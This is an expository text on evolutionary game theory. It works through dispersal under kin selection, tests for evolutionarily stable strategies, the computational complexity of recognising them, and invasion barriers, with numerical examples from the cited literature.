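Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, finds the same error in the formula for fitness. His formula separates an individual's own tendency to disperse from the average tendency on its home patch. If we change the first and hold the second fixed, dispersal only does harm. But siblings share genes, so the two change together. Frank uses relatedness, r, to measure how closely they do, and finds that the stable fraction of dispersers is (r−c)/(r−c²) as long as r exceeds c.

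| Who controls dispersal | r | Stable fraction if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asexual parent or offspring, or a sexual mother | 1 | 83% |
| Each offspring, among full siblings | 1/2 | 65% |
| Each offspring, among half siblings | 1/4 | 24% |

Plants can be closer to the top row than their sexual reproduction might suggest, because the seed coat and fruit express the mother's genes, as Li and Kokko point out. Frank does not expect the formula to predict actual dispersal rates, since it leaves out too much. He thinks the prediction worth testing is that dispersal increases with relatedness among competitors.

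When more adults share a patch, a seed that leaves makes room mostly for non-relatives. In Taylor's model of mated females that disperse, with c = 0.5, the stable fraction that disperses falls from 67% with one female per patch to 42% with two and 10% with ten. It falls to zero in one very large patch, so comparing single seeds gives the right answer in that case.

Van Cleve gives the general method, which replaces one individual's success with lineage fitness, also called invasion fitness. This is the average number of copies that a mutant gene leaves after dispersal, competition and every other stage of the life cycle, when we pick the gene at random from all its carriers descended from the original mutants. We write it here as a growth factor λ, so the mutant invades if λ is above one. The corresponding cost is D = −ln λ. With one adult per site, λ is the function already derived for the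 seeds.

In more complicated populations, mutants live in different circumstances, and λ depends on how many live in each. Van Cleve describes how to calculate λ with a matrix, a table whose entries give how many mutants, or groups containing mutants, of each kind arise from each kind in the previous generation. After repeated multiplication by this matrix, the numbers of mutants or groups eventually change by a constant factor each generation. That factor is λ, the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

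Kisdi's model is a good test because it combines solitary sites with one large patch. Suppose half of all sites are solitary and half are in the large patch, half of dispersers die, residents disperse 20% of their offspring, and mutants disperse 40%. A mutant parent leaves 1.08 successors on average from a solitary site, where dispersal reduces competition among its offspring, but only 0.89 from the large patch. Mutants therefore accumulate in solitary sites until about 68% of them live there. Weighted by that share, the average is 1.02, so the mutants invade. If we weighted the two kinds of site equally, we would get 0.98 and wrongly conclude that the mutants die out.

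## Testing a resident strategy against every mutant

Once we know the costs, we can check whether a resident strategy x is evolutionarily stable. Any mix of the pure strategies other than x is a possible mutant, so there are infinitely many. If individuals meet in random pairs, we need at most two comparisons for each mutant, and a calculation with the cost matrix can check all the mutants at once.

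### Two comparisons for each mutant

Let a = D(y,x) − D(x,x) be the mutant's extra cost against residents, and let b = D(y,y) − D(x,y) be its extra cost against mutants. The gap in cost in the mixed population is then

D(y,x_ε) − D(x,x_ε) = (1−ε)a + εb = a + ε(b−a).

If a is not zero, it determines the sign of this difference for every small enough ε. If a is zero, the difference is εb, which has the same sign at every share. So x is an ESS exactly if every other strategy y meets two conditions:

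1. D(y,x) ≥ D(x,x).
2. If D(y,x) = D(x,x), then D(y,y) > D(x,y).

This is Maynard Smith and Price's formal definition, written in costs. We can call the second condition the tie-break.

In the original Stag Hunt, a hare hunter among stag hunters loses 1 more than a stag hunter does, so a = 1. Against a hare hunter, another hare hunter loses 1 and a stag hunter loses 4, so b = −3. The hare hunters' extra cost is therefore 1 − 4ε, which stays positive until they make up a quarter of the population. Finding a limit that holds for all mutants at once takes a separate calculation. In the altered Stag Hunt, a is 0 and b is still −3, so Stag fails the tie-break.

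If no strategy strictly invades x, x is a Nash equilibrium. To be an ESS, x must also pass the tie-break against every mutant that ties with it. If no mutant ties, as among large beetles, x is an ESS.

### Why mixed strategies always have ties

An equilibrium without ties must be a pure strategy. Suppose x mixes Hawk and Dove, and Hawk costs less against x. An individual could then lower its cost by playing Hawk more often, so x would not be an equilibrium. All the pure strategies in an equilibrium mixture must therefore cost the same against it, and so must every other mixture of them. Whether a mixed resident can resist these mutants depends on the tie-break.

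Conitzer (2018), in *The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, works through a version of Hawk-Dove with simpler numbers than the one used earlier. Subtracting the payoffs from 2 gives these costs:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to a hawk | 3 | 0 |
| Cost to a dove | 2 | 1 |

If the residents play Hawk half the time, a hawk and a dove each lose 1.5 on average. A mutant that plays Hawk with probability q also loses 1.5, whatever q is, so every mutant ties. For the tie-break we need the costs against mutants:

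D(q,q) = 3q² + 2(1−q)q + (1−q)² = 1 + 2q²

D(½,q) = ½(3q) + ½(1+q) = ½ + 2q

D(q,q) − D(½,q) = 2q² − 2q + ½ = 2(q−½)².

The square is positive for every q other than ½, so the half-and-half strategy is an ESS. Mutants that play either Hawk or Dove more than half the time push that action's share of play above one half, which makes it the more costly choice, and they choose it more often than the residents do.

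The formula also shows that selection is weak against mutants that resemble the residents. Against a pure hawk, another pure hawk loses 3, while a resident loses 2.5. Against a mutant with q = 0.6, another such mutant loses 1.72, while a resident loses 1.70. If these mutants make up 1% of the population, they lose only 0.0002 more than residents do.

Geritz shows in a course exercise that testing the pure mutants is enough in a pairwise game with two pure strategies. A mixed mutant lies on the line between the resident and a pure mutant, and the tie-break has the same result all along that line. With three or more pure strategies, testing only the pure mutants may not be enough.

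### Neutral stability

In some games, tied mutants do as well as the residents even against other mutants. Sandholm illustrates this with Rock-Paper-Scissors, varying the size of the gain from winning and the loss from losing, while a draw scores zero. The resident x plays each option a third of the time, and again every mutant ties. The table compares x with pure Rock, measuring cost as how far a payoff falls short of the payoff for a win.

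| Gain from winning | Penalty for losing | D(Rock,Rock) | D(x,Rock) | Status of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | ESS |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neutrally stable |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | Neither |

Every other mutant behaves like rock here. For any mutant y, D(y,y) − D(x,y) is ½(gain − penalty) times the sum of the squared differences between y and x, so its sign depends only on whether the gain exceeds the penalty.

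A strategy x is neutrally stable if it is a Nash equilibrium and tied mutants never do better than x, so that D(y,y) ≥ D(x,y) for every mutant y that ties with x. Every ESS is neutrally stable. The last game in the table has no neutrally stable strategy.

Games without an ESS are not rare. In *The Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, Etessami and Lochbihler vary the payoff for a draw in Rock-Paper-Scissors, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1. If a draw is worth less than 0, the even mixture is an ESS, and if it is worth more than 1, Rock, Paper and Scissors are each an ESS. The game has no ESS if a draw is worth anything from 0 to 1.

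A strategy can also lose its status as an ESS merely because the model lists the same behaviour twice. Suppose the hawks in Conitzer's game come in two colours that behave identically, and we list them as separate strategies. Residents that use each colour a quarter of the time and Dove half the time earn the same as mutants that use one colour half the time and Dove half the time, both against residents and against mutants. Conitzer proves that no ESS can include a pure strategy with an exact duplicate. Dove alone is not an equilibrium, so this game has no ESS. But the balance between hawks and doves is as stable as before, and only the proportions of the two colours can drift. When a model has no ESS, it is therefore worth checking whether two of its strategies are the same.

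Wandering is not always harmless: the Mice that drift into a population of Retaliators can open the way for Prober-Retaliators. (If costs vary at random between generations, two strategies with equal average costs can still have different long-run growth rates.)

### When costs are not averages over pairs

The tie-break depends on the mutants' extra cost changing linearly with ε, from a when ε is 0 to b when ε is 1. Cressman and Apaloo use this linearity in their derivation. If a is 0, the extra cost has the same sign in a population made up entirely of mutants as it does when mutants are 1% of the population. But if costs are not linear in the population state, the extra cost follows a curve, and we can't infer its sign at small ε from its value when ε is 1.

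Three-player interactions are enough to cause this. Blanc and Hansen (2022), in *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, mention cooperative hunting by killer whales as a natural case with many participants. Ganzfried (2025), in *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Multiplayer Games*, gives a three-player game with two pure strategies, A and B. The costs are shortfalls from the highest payoff.

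| | Both partners use A | One uses A, one B | Both partners use B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to an A-user | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Cost to a B-user | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the residents play A and B equally often, both strategies cost 2.5, so a mutant that always plays B ties. In a population of such mutants, a mutant loses 2 and a resident loses 3. By the pairwise tie-break, the residents would fail. The costs in mixed populations show otherwise:

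| Share of B-mutants | Cost to a resident | Cost to a B-mutant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.550 | 2.585 |
| 33.3% | 2.667 | 2.667 |
| 50% | 2.750 | 2.625 |
| 100% | 3 | 2 |

The residents do better as long as the mutants make up less than a third of the population. They also do better than A-mutants at every population share, and their strategy is an ESS.

The opposite mistake is possible in the same game. Playing A one third of the time is also an equilibrium. In a population that uses only A, an A-user loses 4 and a resident who plays A one third of the time loses 1.33, so the resident would pass the pairwise tie-break against A. But A-mutants have a lower cost than residents whenever they make up less than a quarter of the population.

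For groups of three, the correct test has up to three comparisons, because a player's two partners may include no mutants, one or two. Ganzfried takes this test from earlier work by Broom, Cannings and Vickers. We first compare the mutant's cost with the resident's when both partners are residents. If the costs tie, we compare them when one partner is a mutant, and if they tie again, when both are. The resident passes if it has the lower cost in the first comparison that is not a tie. In the example, when the partners are one B-mutant and one half-and-half resident, a B-mutant loses 3 and a resident loses 2.75, so the half-and-half strategy passes.

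Drivers on a congested road do not interact in groups of a fixed size, so there is no such list of comparisons. Instead, we use the definition and calculate D(y,x_ε) − D(x,x_ε) as a function of ε. Day and Taylor state the condition in this form for a general fitness function. If the difference is zero at ε = 0, its slope there is usually enough to tell whether x resists small groups using y. If the slope is positive, x resists them, and if it is negative, they do better than the residents. If the slope is also zero, we need the curvature, or the costs at a few small shares of y. In a pairwise game with a tie, the slope is b, so this rule reduces to the tie-break.

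Suppose a main road takes 10 + 20u² minutes when a share u of drivers use it, and a back road always takes 15. If every driver takes each road half the time, both roads take 15 minutes. If a share ε of drivers switch to using only the main road, their trips take 5ε + 2.5ε² minutes longer on average than the other drivers' trips. If they switch to using only the back road instead, the difference is 5ε − 2.5ε². Both differences have slope 5 at ε = 0, so the even split resists a small share of either kind of mutant.

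### Checking all mutants together

For pairwise games, we can put the costs c_ij in a matrix C. Then D(y,x) = yᵀCx, where yᵀ is the list of probabilities y written as a row.

Comparing every mutant with x in a population of residents requires calculating only each pure strategy's cost against x. A mixed strategy's cost against x is a weighted average of the costs of its pure strategies, so no mixed strategy can cost less than the lowest-cost pure strategy. If every pure strategy that x uses has this lowest cost, x is a Nash equilibrium.

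We then keep all the pure strategies that share this lowest cost, including any that x does not use. Etessami and Lochbihler call this set the extended support of x. A mutant that ever plays anything outside the set has a higher cost against x, so the tied mutants are exactly the blends of strategies within it. For these, the tie-break becomes

D(y,y) − D(x,y) = (y−x)ᵀCy = (y−x)ᵀC(y−x) > 0.

The two matrix expressions are equal because a tie means (y−x)ᵀCx = 0. The strategy x is an ESS if the last expression is positive for every blend y other than x. Matrix criteria of this kind go back to Haigh's *Game theory and evolution* (1975), and Abakuks and Bomze later developed them.

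What remains is a question about directions, because a mutant twice as far from x in the same direction has four times the extra cost against its own kind. If x uses every strategy in the extended support, y−x can point in any direction whose entries sum to zero. Choose one of the strategies, k, and for every pair i and j of the others calculate

m_ij = c_ij − c_ik − c_kj + c_kk.

We replace m_ij and m_ji by their average, then calculate the determinants of the matrix's top-left blocks, starting with a single entry and adding one row and column at a time. The resident is an ESS if and only if all of these determinants are positive. The matrix for Conitzer's Hawk-Dove game has only one entry, 3 − 0 − 2 + 1 = 2, which is the coefficient in 2(q−½)². For Rock-Paper-Scissors with a gain of 2 and a penalty of 1, the determinants are 1 and 0.75, so the even mixture is an ESS.

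If x does not include some of the tied strategies, a mutant can raise their weight above zero but cannot lower it. The matrix expression then has to be positive only for changes that leave those weights at zero or raise them, a condition called copositivity. Positive determinants are still sufficient but no longer necessary.

Etessami and Lochbihler's proofs use a game in which this matters. Converted to costs, one version has these rules:

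- Nobody loses anything against a resident.
- A resident loses 1/3 against any mutant.
- There are several types of mutant, and some pairs of types are compatible. Mutants of compatible types lose nothing against each other.
- Mutants of incompatible types, or of the same type, lose 1 each.

Every mutant has the same cost against residents as the residents do. If there are only two types and they are incompatible, a mutant that plays them with probabilities p and q has an extra cost of ⅔(p+q)² against its own kind. This is positive for every mutant, so the resident is an ESS. But the two-by-two determinant is zero, because the expression vanishes at p = 1 and q = −1, which no mutant can play because probabilities can't be negative.

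With more types, testing pure mutants is not enough. A mutant that plays a single type loses 1 against its own kind, more than the 1/3 a resident would lose. A mutant that splits its play equally between two compatible types loses 1/2 against its own kind. With three mutually compatible types, the loss falls to 1/3, equal to the resident's, so the resident is not an ESS. With four, the loss is 1/4, and the mutants do better than the residents.

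Ganzfried's experiments suggest how often an equilibrium survives every pure mutant but fails against a mixed one. In 100 random three-player games with eight pure strategies each, the program found 1,482 equilibria. Of these, 109 had no ties and were therefore ESSs, and pure mutants eliminated 1,167 others. Of the remaining 206, 57 failed against some mixed mutant. Testing only pure mutants would have wrongly accepted those 57 along with the 258 true ESSs.

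One way to check copositivity is to go through every subset of the tied strategies that x does not use, but the number of subsets doubles with each additional strategy, from about a thousand for ten strategies to about a billion for thirty. *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) instead uses numerical optimisation to search for the tied mutant y with the smallest value of D(y,y) − D(x,y). If that value is zero or negative, x is not an ESS. The search has to leave out mutants very close to x, because their values are nearly zero whether or not x is an ESS. In a signalling game based on cancer, the method found seven symmetric equilibria, three of which were ESSs.

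### How hard the problem is

The tie-break also helps narrow the search for every ESS of a game. If x is an ESS and y ties with it, then D(y,y) > D(x,y), so y-users could lower their cost by switching to x, and y is not an equilibrium. This means that no blend of the strategies in x's extended support, other than x itself, can be an equilibrium. The pure strategies used by one ESS therefore cannot all be used by another, a result that Cressman and Apaloo credit to Bishop and Cannings. If an ESS uses every pure strategy, it is the only ESS in the game.

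Each set of pure strategies therefore yields at most one ESS, and there are 7 sets to try with three strategies and 255 with eight. This rule also holds only for pairwise games. In the three-player example, both B alone and the equal mixture of A and B are ESSs.

The signs of the cost differences can sometimes rule out a candidate without further calculation. Çelik, Isoldi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* that some patterns of interaction between species can never produce stable coexistence, and that each such pattern corresponds to a class of pairwise games in which no ESS uses every strategy. The simplest case has three strategies, O, P and Q. Suppose P loses more than O does against O and against P, but less than O does against Q. Suppose also that Q loses more than O does against O and against Q, but less than O does against P. No ESS can then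 use all three, because P and Q do better as they become more common together, which makes any equilibrium containing all three a tipping point.

Testing a resident against every mutant can become impractical in large games. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. They have an efficient method for checking a Nash equilibrium, but know of none for checking an ESS. In the game with compatible types, suppose a resident loses 1/k against a mutant instead of 1/3. The resident is then an ESS exactly if no k types are all compatible with one another. Looking for such a group is the clique problem, which has no known efficient general method, although a group is easy to verify once found.

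Recognising an ESS is therefore coNP-complete, a result that follows from the work of Etessami and Lochbihler and of Noam Nisan. A mutant that the residents fail to resist is a short proof that a strategy is not an ESS, but there may be no short proof that a strategy is one. *On the computational complexity of evolution* (Avramopoulos, 2015) shows that the problem remains coNP-complete in games where both players always have the same payoff. An ESS of such a game is a strict local minimum of the population's average cost, so recognising these minima is also coNP-complete.

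Deciding whether a game has any ESS is harder still, as far as anyone knows, because we need a strategy x that resists every possible y. Etessami and Lochbihler proved that this problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, where a yes answer has a short proof, and every problem in coNP, where a no answer has one. Conitzer then showed that it is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of questions of the form "is there a choice that no reply can defeat?" Conitzer finds this ironic because evolution is often supposed to explain how a population could reach equilibrium by a simple process, yet the main equilibrium concept in evolutionary game theory is harder to compute than Nash equilibrium.

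Blanc and Hansen prove that checking a given strategy in a five-player game is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has no solution in real numbers. They think this is probably strictly harder than the two-player problem.

These results all concern the worst case, and the worst cases for checking a given strategy depend on exact ties with strategies the resident does not use. If there are no such ties, computing the determinants settles the question quickly. Etessami and Lochbihler cite a theorem of John Harsanyi's which implies that almost all games have no such ties, in the sense that a game with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range contains one with probability zero. Deciding whether a game has an ESS without such ties is still NP-complete, because there may be a great many candidates to check.

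Random games also tend to have an ESS that is easy to find. Melissourgos and Spirakis (2017), in *Existence of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies Remains Hard to Decide*, cite a result by Hart and colleagues that when the payoffs of a pairwise game are drawn independently from common distributions such as the normal or uniform, the probability that some ESS mixes just two pure strategies approaches one as the number of pure strategies grows. They show that deciding whether an ESS exists remains coNP-hard when the payoffs in the hard games can vary within certain intervals. But payoffs that start out equal have to change together, so the games keep much of their special structure. Real models can have such structure too, for instance when two fighting styles differ only in their response to an attack that neither ever starts.

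The calculations are practical for small games, and can be done by hand when there are only two or three strategies. Ganzfried's program took about 15 seconds on average on a laptop to search a three-player game with eight strategies for all ESSs, and less than a second for games with up to five strategies.

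## How large a group of mutants a population can resist

An evolutionarily stable strategy resists mutants as long as they are few enough. If there are two strategies and their users meet in random pairs, we can calculate how few from four costs.

### The barrier between two strategies

Suppose the residents use strategy A and the mutants use strategy B.

| | Among A-users | Among B-users |
|---|---|---|
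| Cost to an A-user | 1 | 7 |
| Cost to a B-user | 4 | 0 |

A lone B-user loses 4 while the A-users around it lose 1, so B does not invade A. But an A-user loses 7 when it meets a B-user, and two B-users that meet lose nothing. When B-users make up a share ε of the population, an A-user therefore loses 1 + 6ε on average and a B-user loses 4 − 4ε. Both lose 2.8 at ε = 0.3, and B-users lose less than A-users only above that share.

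The invasion barrier is the share of mutants below which the residents still have the lower cost. In meetings with residents, a mutant's extra cost is a = 4 − 1 = 3. In meetings with mutants it is b = 0 − 7 = −7. The extra cost in the mixed population, (1−ε)a + εb, reaches zero at

ε = a/(a−b) = 3/(3+7) = 0.3.

The same formula gives the limit of one quarter found earlier for hare hunters in the original Stag Hunt. If b is zero or positive, the residents of an ESS do better than the mutants whenever the mutants' share of the population is below 1, so the barrier is 1.

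A small difference in the initial size of a group of B-users can decide whether it dies out or takes over. If the costs are negative logarithms of survival, the ratio of B-users to A-users changes by a factor of exp(10ε − 3) each generation. The table shows two groups of B-users, one starting just below the barrier and the other just above it.

| Generation | Start at 29% | Start at 31% |
|---|---|---|
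| 0 | 29% | 31% |
| 1 | 27.0% | 33.2% |
| 2 | 21.5% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 66.2% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 98.7% |

A population of B-users would be better off than the residents are, since its members lose 0 instead of 1. The barrier protects A all the same. B-users resist A-users too, up to a share of 0.7, and the two barriers add up to 1 because they mark the same point from opposite ends. Game theorists call the strategy with the higher barrier, here B, risk dominant. It has the lower cost for a player who thinks that an opponent is equally likely to use either strategy. (In a finite population, chance can carry the descendants of even one mutant across the barrier.)

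### One barrier per mutant, or one for all

A mutant may also mix A and B. If it plays B with probability q, a share ε of such mutants adds only εq of B to the population, which reaches 0.3 when ε = 0.3/q. Mutants that play B half the time therefore have a barrier of 0.6, and those that play it less than 30% of the time never do better than the residents. Pure B has the lowest barrier, so any group of mutants with a share below 0.3 does worse than the residents. This makes 0.3 a uniform invasion barrier.

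The definition of an ESS requires only a positive barrier against each mutant. There are infinitely many mutants, so their barriers could get arbitrarily close to zero. In that case, however small a group size we chose, some mutant would do better than the residents in a group of that size.

With more than two strategies, a mixed mutant can have a lower barrier than any pure mutant. Suppose residents lose nothing against each other and 5 against any mutant, and there are two mutant strategies. Each loses 1 against residents, 5 against itself and nothing against the other. A group playing only one of them never does better than the residents, because it loses more against residents and just as much against itself, so checking only pure mutants would give a barrier of 100%. But a mutant that plays each strategy half the time loses only 2.5 against others like it, while a resident loses 5 against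 them. Its barrier is 1/(1+2.5), or about 29%, which is also the uniform barrier for this game.

### Why every ESS of a pairwise game has a uniform barrier

*A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, a 1979 letter by Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund, covers pairwise games with finitely many pure strategies. It uses an algebraic step to get from the definition of an ESS to a condition on all nearby populations. This step requires that the barriers cannot shrink towards zero, and the letter omits the short argument for that.

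We call a mutant extreme if it never plays at least one of the pure strategies that the resident x uses. If we extend a straight line from x through any other strategy until some probability falls to zero, the line ends at an extreme mutant y, because that probability was positive at x. The strategy on the line is therefore a blend (1−t)x + ty. A share ε of blend-users changes the population exactly as a share tε of y-users would, and a blend-user's extra cost is t times that of a y-user. The blend's barrier is thus at least as high as y's, just as the occasional B-players had a higher barrier than pure B. This means we only need to check the extreme mutants.

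Among these mutants, the barrier varies continuously with the mutant y. Both a and b are continuous in y, so the barrier is too wherever a is positive. Where a is zero, y ties with x, and the tie-break condition for an ESS guarantees that b is positive. Because b is continuous, it is also positive for mutants sufficiently close to y, so the barrier is 1 for all of them.

The extreme mutants form a closed and bounded set, so the limit of any convergent sequence of extreme mutants is also an extreme mutant. A continuous function on such a set attains its smallest value at some point in the set. Every extreme mutant has a positive barrier, so the smallest barrier is positive, and it works against all mutants.

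### Doing better than average in every nearby population

We can restate the uniform barrier without mentioning mutants. Let z = (1−ε)x + εy be the mixed population. The average cost in z is D(z,z) = (1−ε)D(x,z) + εD(y,z), so

D(z,z) − D(x,z) = ε[D(y,z) − D(x,z)].

The mutants have a higher cost than the residents, who play x, exactly when x has a lower cost than the population average. A strategy x is locally superior if this holds, that is, if D(x,z) < D(z,z), in every population z that is close enough to x but different from it.

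We can measure the distance between two populations by the share of play that would have to change to turn one into the other. Because z − x = ε(y − x), a share ε of mutants moves the population by at most ε. If x does better than average in every population within a distance r, then r is a uniform barrier.

Conversely, suppose x has a uniform barrier. Any nearby population z mixes x with a share ε of an extreme mutant. An extreme mutant omits one of the pure strategies in x, so its distance from x is at least s, the smallest probability that x gives to any strategy it uses. The distance from x to z is therefore at least εs. If that distance is less than s times the barrier, ε must be below the barrier, so x costs less than the average in z. Blanc and Hansen credit this equivalence to Palm, who published it in 1984.

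Both halves of the argument require only that an individual who randomises bears the average cost of the strategies it plays, so costs need not be averages over pairs. Local superiority is therefore the more useful form in games such as road congestion, where the mutants' extra cost follows a curve and the formula a/(a−b) does not apply. We check one inequality over a region of populations instead of a separate curve for every mutant.

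In the earlier example of a main road and a back road, the residents use each half the time. If the main road's share is u, the average trip is longer than a resident's by

(u − ½)(20u² − 5) = 20(u − ½)²(u + ½) minutes.

This is positive for every u other than ½, so the even split resists every mutant at every share.

In the three-player game from Ganzfried's work, the residents play A half the time and B half the time. They lose less than the population average whenever A makes up more than a third of all play, except at exactly one half. This interval determines how large a share of each kind of mutant the residents can resist. Mutants that always play B bring the population to the edge of the interval at a share of one third, and mutants that play A a quarter of the time do so at two thirds.

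### An ESS without a uniform barrier

In games with more than two players, an ESS may have no uniform barrier. Milchtaich (2020), in *Static Stability in Games*, gives a game in which individuals meet in random groups of four and have three pure strategies. The residents always play strategy 1. The table lists the costs for three versions. Negative costs are gains, and any combination not listed has zero cost.

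| Own strategy | Partners' strategies | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 2 | 18 | 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 3 | −4 | −20 | −4 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | −3 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 3 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 3 | −4 | −12 | −2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 15 | 4 |

A resident has zero cost whatever its partners do, so a mutant's extra cost relative to a resident is its own cost. Among three residents, a mutant also has zero cost, so every mutant ties with the residents.

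The extreme mutants are those that never play strategy 1. Let m be the probability that such a mutant plays strategy 2, so that it plays strategy 3 with probability 1−m. If we average over all the possible groups in version 1, most of the terms cancel, and the mutants' extra cost at a share ε is

3ε(2m² − 4mε + ε²).

When m and ε are small, each term corresponds to one kind of group. The m² term comes from the rare cases in which users of strategy 2 meet another user of strategy 2 and lose 2. The middle term comes from users of strategy 2 that meet two users of strategy 3 and gain 4. The last term comes from groups in which everyone uses strategy 3.

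If m is positive, the first term is the largest when the mutants' share is very small, so the residents do better. As the share grows, the middle term, which favors the mutants, reduces the residents' advantage to zero at ε = (2−√2)m, or about 0.59m. If m is zero, only the last term remains, and the residents do better at every share. Each mutant therefore has a positive barrier, which makes strategy 1 an ESS, but the barrier approaches zero as m does.

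| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier if m = 10% | 5.9% | 13.7% | 100% |
| Barrier if m = 1% | 0.59% | 1.37% | 100% |
| Barrier if m = 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform barrier | None | None | 100% |

The proof for pairwise games fails at the mutant that always plays strategy 3. This mutant ties with the residents unless all three of its partners are also mutants, in which case it loses. Mutants that play strategy 2 with a small probability and strategy 3 otherwise get a different outcome in the groups where the pure mutant tied, so their barriers can be close to zero even though the pure mutant's barrier is 1.

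In version 2 the extra cost is 3ε(18m² − 20mε + 5ε²), which is negative only when the mutants' share ε is between about 1.37m and 2.63m. In version 3 it is ε[3(2m−ε)² + (1−m)⁴ε²], which is always positive. Milchtaich gives a condition that is stronger than being an ESS but weaker than being an ESS with a uniform barrier. It requires that, for every mutant strategy close to the resident one, the mutants' extra cost averaged over all shares from zero to one is positive. Versions 2 and 3 meet it, but version 1 does not.

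Crawford published a theorem in 1990 implying that every ESS of such a game has a uniform barrier, and Hammerstein and Selten repeated it in a 1994 survey. Milchtaich points out that version 2 refutes this theorem. Bomze and Pötscher had already found an error in its proof in 1993.

The mutants' advantage near the resident strategy is very small. With m = 1% and a share of 2% in version 1, they lose 0.000012 less than the residents. An advantage of that size would take a very long time to matter, and in a finite population chance could easily outweigh it.

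### Infinitely many strategies

With infinitely many pure strategies, uniformity can fail even in a pairwise game. Suppose the pure mutant strategies are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Mutant k loses 1/k against residents and nothing against other mutants. Residents lose nothing against each other and 1 against any mutant. The barrier against mutant k is 1/(k+1), which is 50% for the first mutant and 1% for the ninety-ninth. Every mutant, pure or mixed, loses something against residents and so has a positive barrier, but no single positive barrier works against all of them.

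A uniform barrier also does not guarantee local superiority. Hingu, Rao and Shaiju (2016), in *Evolutionary Stability of Polymorphic Population States in Continuous Games*, note that adding small shares of mutants to x can produce every population near x only if there are finitely many pure strategies. For example, suppose the residents spread their play evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1, and a second population spreads its play evenly over the numbers from 0.01 to 1. Only 1% of play differs, but adding a small group of mutants to the first population cannot produce the second, because the remaining residents would still play some numbers below 0.01. A uniform barrier therefore guarantees nothing about the second population.

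Biologists and mathematicians use separate names for the two properties:

| Term | Condition on the resident strategy |
|---|---|
| ESS | Each mutant has its own positive barrier |
| Uninvadable | One positive barrier works against every mutant |
| Strongly uninvadable | It costs less than average in every population within some distance |

Hingu and colleagues trace "uninvadable" to Vickers and Cannings (1987). *Cross entropy minimization in uninvadable states of complex populations* (Bomze, 1991) introduced "strongly uninvadable", which measures distance by how much of the population's play differs. A population with a small share of mutants is always close to the original in this sense, so every strongly uninvadable strategy is uninvadable. Every uninvadable strategy is also an ESS. The last two terms in the table coincide when there are finitely many pure strategies, and all three coincide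 if the game is also pairwise.

The names are easy to misread. In the altered Stag Hunt, no mutant invades Stag in the strict sense, yet Stag is not "uninvadable". Hingu and colleagues also list "strongly unbeatable", which requires only that x never cost more than average in nearby populations. This condition is weaker than "strongly uninvadable" and differs from Hamilton's condition for an unbeatable sex ratio.

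The measure of distance matters too. *Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2017), an earlier version of the 2020 paper, gives an example in which each individual chooses a number y and loses 2y² − 3yz, where z is the population's average choice. Residents choose 0, so they lose nothing. If a share ε of the population are mutants who choose y, each mutant loses (2 − 3ε)y², so the barrier is two thirds for every y. Mutants that vary their choices do no better, so this barrier is uniform.

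But suppose the entire population shifts from 0 to 0.01. Everyone now gains 0.0001, while an individual that still chooses 0 gains nothing. The two populations are as far apart as possible if we measure distance by the share of play that differs, but very close if we measure it by how far each individual has moved. The resident strategy is strongly uninvadable under the first measure, but under the second it does worse than average in populations arbitrarily close to it. The second measure matters for convergence over time, where a strategy can be unstable even though every approximation with finitely many strategies is stable, as Anderson, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evolutionary Games on Infinite Strategy Sets*.

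### Several mutants at once

All these barriers assume that the mutants share one strategy. Ghatak, Rao and Shaiju (2012), in *Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations*, asked whether an ESS also resists several kinds of mutants that arrive together, each as a small share of the population. Their criterion for resistance is that the residents lose less than each mutant group.

Their counterexample has two pure strategies. Two users of the same strategy lose 1 each when they meet, and users of different strategies lose nothing. Playing each strategy half the time is the only ESS. If equal shares of two mutants enter, one playing the first strategy a quarter of the time and the other three quarters of the time, the population as a whole still plays each strategy half the time. A player using either pure strategy therefore still loses ½ on average, so residents and mutants all lose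 the same amount.

If the two mutant groups are unequal in size, one does better than the residents. Suppose the first mutant makes up 2% of the population and the second 1%. The first strategy then accounts for 49.75% of play, so playing it brings a slightly smaller loss. The residents lose 0.5, the larger mutant group loses 0.50125 and the smaller loses 0.49875.

This is consistent with local superiority, because the two groups together count as a single mixed mutant, which loses 0.50042 on average, more than the residents do. A uniform barrier protects the residents against the newcomers as a whole, but not against each group. In this example the smaller group grows relative to the larger until they balance, and then both persist. The population as a whole still plays each strategy half the time.

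Ghatak and colleagues conclude that only a pure strategy can resist several mutants at once, so the mixed ESS of Hawk-Dove cannot. When the residents play a mixed strategy, every pure strategy can enter as a separate group of mutants. Whatever the population's makeup, the residents' cost is a weighted average of the costs of the pure strategies they play, so at least one of those strategies costs no more than the mixture.

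They also show that a strategy that resists any two mutants resists any number of them. A resident x must be an ESS, and no mutant that ties with x may cost less than x against any third strategy. In a pairwise game, a mutant's extra cost is the sum of contributions from its meetings with each group. If no other group contributes a negative amount, adding more groups cannot help a tied mutant. A mutant that does not tie has a fixed extra cost against residents, which outweighs the other contributions if the mutant groups are small enough.

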